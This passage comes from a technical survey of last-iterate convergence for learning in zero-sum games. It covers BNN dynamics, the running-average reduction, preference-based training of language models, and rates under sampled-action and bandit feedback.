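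Anchoring, a pull towards the starting point that fades over time, does achieve an error of order 1/T in every round when combined with optimistic gradient steps. The constant is again a power of the number of actions.

### Convergence without a penalty

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, dislike the tuning that penalties require. The players have to choose τ and decide when to move the reference, which is difficult when they don't know the payoffs and worse when the payoffs change. Zhang and Stella return to an older rule, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics. Let e(i) be the amount by which action i earns more than the player's current average, or zero if it earns less. The rule is

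dp(i)/dt = e(i) − p(i) Σₖ e(k).

Every action that beats the average gains probability at a rate equal to its excess, even if its current probability is zero. The second term subtracts probability from all actions in proportion to their current probabilities, so the total stays at 1. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, an action gains probability in proportion to how much it already has.

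Half the sum of the squared excesses measures distance from equilibrium, and it falls at a rate of at least a constant times its own 3/2 power. It therefore shrinks like 1/t², and the excesses themselves like 1/t. The BNN rule thus converges without a forecast or a reference, but slowly. Close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, it circles almost exactly like the replicator equation, because its inward motion is an order smaller than its rotation.

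For the same reason, the steps must shrink over time. In discrete rounds with a fixed η = 0.2, the outward drift would balance the inward pull while 2x − 1 and 2y − 1 were still about 0.12 from zero, and play would keep circling at that distance. Zhang and Stella use steps of order t^(−2/3) and prove that their measure then shrinks at the rate t^(−2/3), so the excesses are of order t^(−1/3). If the payoffs are noisy, the measure falls only to a level proportional to the noise, because setting negative excesses to zero turns noise that averages to zero into a positive bias.

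Their main evidence for the BNN rule is a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs drift continuously. The rule stayed close to the moving equilibrium, while the regularized replicator equation swung widely around it because its reference point always reflected an earlier game.

### Playing the running average

The 2025 reduction by Cai and colleagues starts from the fact that MWU's average strategies converge, so the players could play those averages. A player who plays an average no longer sees the payoffs that the learning rule needs. But if both players average, each can recover those payoffs because payoffs are linear.

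Each player runs a learning rule privately. In round t:

1. The private rule produces a strategy pₜ, which the player does not play.
2. The player plays the average p̄ₜ of p₁, …, pₜ. The opponent does the same and plays q̄ₜ.
3. The player observes the payoffs Aq̄ₜ. Since payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, t times this vector is the sum of Aq₁, …, Aqₜ.
4. Subtracting the sum for the earlier rounds, which the player already has, leaves Aqₜ. This is what the private rule would have seen if both players had played their private strategies, and the player feeds it to the rule.

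By induction, the private strategies are the same as in ordinary self-play, and the players use the averages of those strategies. No player needs to know the opponent's strategy or exchange messages.

For example, if the private rule is MWU on matching pennies, with the usual start and η = 0.2, player 2's first two private probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.45. Player 2 plays their running averages, 0.5 and then 0.475. In the second round, player 1 sees that heads earns −0.05. Doubling this and subtracting the 0 that heads earned in the first round gives −0.1, which is what heads would have earned against 0.45.

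With OMWU as the private rule, payoffs between 0 and 1, uniform starts and η at most ½, the duality gap of the strategies in round T is at most of order

(ln m + ln n)/(ηT)

for every T and every game. For two players with 100 actions each and η = ½, this is about 18/T. On the slow two-action game with η = 0.1 it gives a gap of at most about 0.003 at round 5,100, when the players who use OMWU directly have a gap of 0.42. The rate combines the 1/T of the best gradient methods with the logarithmic dependence on the number of actions that multiplicative rules have.

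It also bounds what the players lose while they learn. Cai and colleagues use "dynamic regret" for the total extra amount a player would have earned by best-responding in every round. The gap in round t is of order 1/t, so dynamic regret over T rounds grows only like log T. No rule can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than T against a hostile opponent.

The reduction works only if payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so unlike OGDA, it does not extend to general convex-concave problems. Both players must follow it, because step 4 recovers nothing useful from an opponent who doesn't average. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest that each player track regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if that regret grows faster than it should. Step 4 also multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by t, which is a serious problem when players have to estimate those payoffs.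 Players must also be able to average strategies, which is difficult when the strategies are represented by neural networks.

As an algorithm, the reduction fully answers the complaint that no-regret learning converges only on average. The strategies played in each round converge, and each player uses only their own payoffs. The reduction does less to answer the argument that Bailey and Piliouras drew from the 2018 theorem. With MWU as the private rule, the private strategies still spiral to the edge, even though both players show heads with probability close to one half after 10,000 rounds of the running example. The theorem about MWU still holds, but it doesn't apply to the strategies the players actually play.

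If the goal is for two programs to play well against each other while they learn, it doesn't matter where their strategies come from. But the reduction is an odd model of how people or firms behave, because its players choose a private strategy each round and then play the average of all their private strategies so far. They also become very slow to react, since a new private strategy in round t moves actual play only 1/t of the way toward it. If the payoffs changed after 10,000 rounds, the old game would dominate their play for a long time.

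### Learning from preferences

Last-iterate convergence matters in practice for training language models from human preferences. The usual approach gives each response a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. But a population's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

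In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed treating the problem as a zero-sum game instead. Each player picks a response, and the first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's response, minus ½. An equilibrium strategy is a policy (a probability distribution over responses) such that people prefer no other policy to it more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third.

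Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, argue that OMWU suits this game better than the alternatives. Averaging and OGDA's projection are impractical for a large network, and a penalty leaves a bias. Many existing methods also solve a separate optimisation problem in every round, while OMWU needs only simple gradient steps.

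Chen and colleagues prove that OMWU converges at a linear rate after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The equilibrium need not be unique. From a uniform start, play converges to the equilibrium with the highest entropy. If ε is the smallest probability in that equilibrium, their bound on the length of the initial phase grows like 1/ε⁶. The earlier bound of Wei and colleagues grows exponentially in 1/ε. For 10 responses and ε = 0.02, the exponential factor is about 10²⁰⁰ and 1/ε⁶ is about 16 billion. Both are impractically large, but Chen and colleagues believe that their own bound is far from tight.

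The improvement comes from a closer analysis of play near the edge. Earlier proofs bounded progress in each round by the smallest current probability, which can be exponentially small. But if a rare response does better than the current policy, its probability grows by a constant factor every round, so the time it needs to become common is proportional to the logarithm of its starting probability. The slow stretch is therefore much shorter than a round-by-round bound suggests. Lazarsfeld and colleagues found exponentially slow progress next to a corner, but their bound covers only the first 1/π rounds, so the two results don't conflict.

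Chen and colleagues require the equilibrium to use every response, which is a demanding condition, though they call it natural. All responses must then tie against the equilibrium. With two responses, this happens only if people are evenly split between them. With any even number of responses, a preference matrix drawn at random almost never has such an equilibrium. A language model can also produce many responses that nobody would prefer to a sensible one, and these would have probability zero in every equilibrium.

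The experiments use matrices built to have the required property. With 10 responses and a table of probabilities, OMWU converged at a linear rate on every matrix. With 100 responses and a neural network, it did better than five other methods, though by a noisy margin. Methods with a penalty levelled off at a gap set by the strength of the penalty. The three methods that solve a separate problem in each round failed to converge with 10 inner steps, despite an extensive search for good settings, and took 3 to 10 times as long to run. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat the test by fine-tuning a language model.

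## When players see only sampled actions or their own rewards

The theorems so far assume that after every round, each player sees exactly what each action would have earned on average against the opponent's mixed strategy. Real opponents don't reveal their mixed strategies. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.45, player 1 sees only heads or tails in each round, not the probability.

With sampled actions, each player draws an action from their mixed strategy and sees what the opponent drew. A player who knows the payoffs can work out what every action would have earned against that draw, and uses these values in place of the average payoffs against the opponent's mixed strategy. With bandit feedback, a player sees only the reward of the action taken. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid.

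### Multiplicative weights on sampled actions

In matching pennies, sampling turns MWU into a random walk. Player 1's half log-odds a rises by η if player 2 shows heads and falls by η otherwise. Player 2's b falls by η if player 1 shows heads and rises by η otherwise. The average step equals the step ordinary MWU would take from the same position. The next position depends only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain.

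Sampling noise adds to the drift away from equilibrium. Ordinary MWU stays at the equilibrium if it starts there. But with sampled actions and η = 0.2, the first round moves a and b each to either 0.2 or −0.2, so the KL distance rises from 0 to 0.040 whichever sides the coins show. From the usual start of (0.75, 0.5), the expected rise in the first round is 0.035, seven times the rise with exact payoffs.

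Bailey and colleagues call this version stochastic MWU and prove that the KL distance to an interior equilibrium rises in expectation from every position. The distance is a convex function of accumulated payoffs, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the possible random updates is at least its value after the average update. The average update is an exact MWU step, which never lowers the distance. The distance may still fall in any single round.

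Play can get from any position it visits to any other. In matching pennies, a round of tails–tails undoes a round of heads–heads, and a similar sequence exists in any game whose interior equilibrium has rational probabilities. Standard results on Markov chains then imply that, for every fixed step size and any region bounded away from the edge, the expected number of rounds until play returns to the region after leaving it is infinite, and the share of all rounds spent there tends to zero.

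An infinite expected return time doesn't mean that play never returns. A fair random walk on a line has one too, and it always comes back. For matching pennies, a direct calculation shows that play leaves for good. Write X = (2x − 1)², Y = (2y − 1)² and u = tanh² η. One round multiplies the expected value of exp(−KL) by

(1 − u)(1 − XYu) / ((1 − Xu)(1 − Yu)),

which is never above 1, because (1 − X)(1 − Y) is never negative. The chance that the KL distance ever falls from K to a lower value K₀ is therefore at most exp(K₀ − K). Players who have reached a distance of 10 have at most about one chance in 19,000 of ever getting back to 0.1438.

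In two-player games, Bailey and colleagues also show that play gathers at the corners of the strategy space, where both players use pure strategies. They assume that the step is small enough and that no row or column of the payoff matrix has a repeated entry. If we average the probability distribution of the players' strategies over the first T rounds, every limit of this average as T grows puts all its weight on pairs of pure strategies. On each part of the edge, the players are in a smaller game with the remaining actions, and sampling pushes play to the edge of that game too. This push stops only at the corners, where the players' draws are certain and the rule leaves their strategies unchanged.

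They illustrate this with matching pennies started at the equilibrium. Their plots shade the square of strategies by how likely play is to be in each part after 10, 100, 250 and 500 rounds. The shading spreads out from the centre, reaches the edge and collects in the corners. In a simulated match of 3,000 rounds with a step of about 0.1, play keeps moving clockwise around the edge, with long stays at the corners, and a player consistently takes six rounds to go from 37.5% to 62.5% heads.

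The 2018 theorem for exact payoffs shows only that play approaches the edge of the strategy space, so the result for sampled actions is much stronger in large games. The difference is small in matching pennies, because MWU with exact payoffs also spends nearly all its time close to the corners. In both versions, the KL distance near the edge grows by about η per changeover on average. Sampling adds random variation of about √(2η), or 0.63 at η = 0.2.

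As with exact payoffs, long stays should keep regret low. In 90 simulated matches of 20,000 rounds, on random games with 10, 20 or 40 actions per player, regret grew like T raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.73. Bailey and colleagues have not proved that it grows more slowly than T.

### Why a fair coin is enough to unsettle a learner

A fixed step might seem to be the culprit, since it never lets the noise die down. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning*, show that shrinking the step in the standard way doesn't help. They study games with two actions per player in which every equilibrium is interior, and make three assumptions about player 1's rule:

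- It ignores player 1's own past draws.
- It uses only the round number and the share of rounds in which player 2 took each action.
- Its regret after t rounds is at most of order √t against every opponent, which is the best possible rate.

MWU with a step of order 1/√t satisfies all three. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that if player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy in every round, player 1's strategy does not converge to equilibrium. There are arbitrarily late rounds in which player 1's strategy is at least a fixed distance from equilibrium with at least a fixed probability.

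To see why in matching pennies, suppose that player 2 tosses a fair coin for most of t rounds and then shows heads in each of the last α√t. During the coin tosses, all of player 1's actions earn the same on average. In the last stretch, playing heads would earn 1 per round. If α is large, a player whose regret is at most of order √t cannot miss most of those winnings, and so must lean clearly towards heads at some point in the stretch. But the extra heads change player 2's overall share of heads by only about α/√t, and a fair coin repeatedly produces deviations that large by chance, so a player who looks only at the share must react to those chance deviations too.

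If player 1 uses MWU with a uniform start and a step of 1/√t, then after t rounds a is player 2's surplus of heads over tails divided by √t. When player 2 tosses a fair coin, a is close to a standard normal variable for every large t. In any late round, player 1's probability of heads therefore has a 58% chance of being outside the range 0.25 to 0.75, and a 27% chance of being outside 0.1 to 0.9. With exact payoffs, player 1's probability of heads would stay at one half forever.

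The argument depends on the regret rate. Muthukumar and colleagues show that a rule with regret of order t^r must react to a surplus of order t^r. When r = 1/2, a fair coin's ordinary fluctuations are large enough to trigger this reaction, but when r = 3/4 they almost never are, so a rule with higher regret could still converge.

It remains a conjecture that play also fails to converge when both players learn. The proof extends to opponents whose record of actions keeps a minimum of randomness, which Muthukumar and colleagues call "shaky hands". Any fixed sequence of strategies that approaches equilibrium quickly enough has this property. But if both players learn, each player's draws depend on the other's earlier draws, and nobody has shown that enough randomness remains.

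Optimistic rules also fail when players see only sampled actions. OMWU counts the latest round twice, but this adds only one coin toss to a surplus that typically strays by about √t tosses after t rounds, so its effect vanishes as t grows. Counting the latest round twice amounts to forecasting that the next round will be similar, which relies on payoffs changing gradually, and the result of one coin toss doesn't help predict the next.

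A small fixed step doesn't make OMWU converge either. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, sampling increases the KL distance to equilibrium by about η² per round. The forecast reduces that distance in proportion to the variance of the expected payoffs, which is zero at equilibrium. The reduction grows further out, and the two effects balance when, for example, x and y are both about 0.85. Because both effects are of order η², a smaller step slows the movement of the strategies without bringing them closer to the equilibrium.

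### A strategy that hides what the opponent needs to learn

Under bandit feedback, players usually estimate payoffs by dividing the reward they received by the probability of the action they took, and setting the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are right on average but very noisy for rare actions. Standard bandit rules still keep regret to order √T, so the players' average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2). *The Harder Path* proves a slower limit of T^(−1/4) for last iterates, using the game below, in which each entry is the probability that player 1 must pay player 2 one unit.

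| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε is small, and player 1 doesn't know whether it is positive or negative. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is fifty-fifty for every ε. Player 1's equilibrium probability of top is 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.515 for ε = 0.01 and 0.485 for ε = −0.01, so player 1 has to learn the sign of ε.

If player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy, player 1 loses a unit with probability exactly one half, whichever action player 1 takes and whatever ε is, so player 1's rewards contain no information about ε. If player 2 instead plays left with probability ½ + δ, player 1's probability of losing a unit when playing top is ½ + δ/3 − 2δε. Reversing the sign of ε changes this probability by 4δε, and detecting that change takes on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds.

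Suppose that ε = 0.01. If player 2 always played left, so that δ = ½, player 1 would need about 40,000 rounds, ignoring constants. But for the last iterates to converge, player 2 must also play well in every round, which means staying within about ε of fifty-fifty. So δ can be only about 0.01, and player 1 needs about 100 million rounds. In general, the players need on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds instead of 1/ε², so the error after T rounds is at least of order T^(−1/4).

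The theorem assumes that player 1 never sees player 2's actions, and it measures error by the root mean square of the duality gap. If only the expected gap matters, the limit is T^(−1/3), because rare bad play adds little to the expectation. Exploring freely in a share p of the rounds adds about p to the expected gap, and the pT exploratory rounds leave an estimation error of about 1/√(pT). Both terms are about T^(−1/3) when p = T^(−1/3).

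### Rules that reach the limit

In 2023 Yang Cai and colleagues proved the first last-iterate rate for bandit feedback, T^(−1/8) with high probability. The reduction in which players play their running averages improved this to T^(−1/5) in 2025. Because the reduction magnifies errors in the observed payoffs, players who can only estimate their payoffs must hold each average fixed for many rounds, and for longer in each successive phase.

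*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the reduction to strategies from any bounded convex set, such as a range of prices. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds, so n phases take about n⁴ rounds. The gap after n phases is of order 1/n, so after T rounds it is about T^(−1/4).

This matches the exponent of the lower bound, but the players see more than in ordinary bandit feedback. Each player learns the exact expected payoff of the two mixed strategies, not the reward of one sampled action. In half of the rounds, a player plays the average, and in the other half the average shifted slightly towards a test strategy. Subtracting one payoff from the other and dividing by the size of the shift gives the payoff of the test strategy. The only noise comes from the opponent's small shifts,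 so the error stays small after the division. With sampled actions, the division would magnify the sampling noise by a factor of about t² in phase t.

*The Harder Path* gives two rules for players who see only the rewards of their sampled actions. In the first, the players either take a step of a standard bandit rule or play the average it has produced so far. They share one random number at the start so that both do the same thing in each round. The second rule adds an entropy penalty of strength τ. After T rounds, the players are within order 1/(τ√T) of the equilibrium of the modified game, which is within order τ of a true one, so the best choice is τ = T^(−1/4). The players must know T in advance, and the bound applies only near the end of the match. With two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.71 after 10,000 rounds, while the gap can't exceed 1 in any case.

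Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Their rule replaces the entropy with the log barrier, which limits the effect of noisy payoff estimates. When a player samples an action that had probability 0.001, the estimate of its payoff can be 1,000 times the reward, and MWU would multiply the action's probability by an exponential of that estimate. A log-barrier step changes the probability by a fraction of only about η, however rare the action is.

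The penalty weakens like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and the steps shrink like t^(−3/4). Fiegel and colleagues track how strongly the modified payoffs still push the players, rather than the distance to a moving equilibrium. In round t, the square of this push shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/t, and noise adds a term of order t^(−3/2). The square therefore settles at order t^(−1/2), and the push at order t^(−1/4). With high probability, this bound holds in all rounds simultaneously. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the rule uses the player's own draws, and its steps are too small for √t lucky heads to move it far. Fiegel and colleagues also extend the rule to games with several moves and hidden information.

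The bound depends heavily on the number of actions. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, worked through the proof and found that it bounds the gap at order d² t^(−1/4) for d actions per player, compared with d^(1/5) t^(−1/5) for the reduction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller only after d³⁶ rounds, which is about 70 billion for two actions. The faster rate answers the theoretical question, but on the proven bounds alone, the reduction is better for any match that players could complete.

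Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved the same exponent for Markov games, where the players' actions also determine which game they play next. The best earlier rate in the same setting was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do. Each player must also estimate the value of future states, and those estimates change the game being learned. The rule therefore updates them in small steps, and only after every state has been visited at least once since the last update.

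### When players see the opponent's actions

In the game with the unknown ε, player 1's difficulty disappears if player 1 can see player 2's actions. Player 1 can then estimate the loss from playing top against left separately from the loss from playing top against right, even if player 2 plays left and right equally often. About 1/ε² rounds are enough. Companies can often see their competitors' prices, and a program that selects two responses for a person to compare knows both of them.

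Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the last iterates can reach a rate of t^(−1/2) in every game with this limited feedback. The obvious approach, playing the best strategy according to the estimates with some uniform exploration mixed in, reaches only t^(−1/4) because some pairs of actions come up only when both players explore in the same round. If each explores with probability p, that happens in a fraction p² of rounds.

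The players can't simply drop pairs of actions that look bad either. Hait and colleagues give an example with three actions per player, where the entries are what player 1 pays:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Action 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

When both players choose action 3, the gap is 2ε. To learn this, they have to sample the two entries that contain ε, and the action pair for each of those entries has a gap of 1 + ε.

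Their rule works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, both players estimate the matrix from the previous epoch's data, add a log-barrier penalty, solve the resulting game, and play the solution until the epoch ends. The main step of the proof shows that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next, so the players always have enough data on the actions they are about to use. In two simulated security games of 10 million rounds, with 61 by 21 and 39 by 35 actions, the rule consistently had a smaller gap than five other rules, four of which ignore the opponent's actions.

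Hait and colleagues proved a bound of order d²/√t, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhang reduced this to √(d/t), which no rule can beat by more than logarithmic factors. This is because, if all of player 2's actions are equivalent, player 1 is choosing among d slot machines, and the known lower bound for that problem applies. Zhang's rule again has the players play averages of private strategies. It gives less weight to rounds in which the private strategy is far from the one played, since those rounds produce the noisiest estimates.

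The table lists the guarantees that hold with high probability in every round, for d actions per player and rewards of sampled actions.

| Rule | Sees opponent's actions | Gap in round t, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | no | √d · t^(−1/8) |
| Playing the running average, 2025 | no | d^(1/5) · t^(−1/5) |
| Fiegel and colleagues | no | d² · t^(−1/4) |
| Hait and colleagues | yes | d² · t^(−1/2) |
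| Zhang | yes | d^(1/2) · t^(−1/2) |

The optimal rate comes with large constants. In a game with two actions per player and a failure probability of 10%, the first phase of Zhang's rule lasts at least 3.9 million rounds and reduces the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1.
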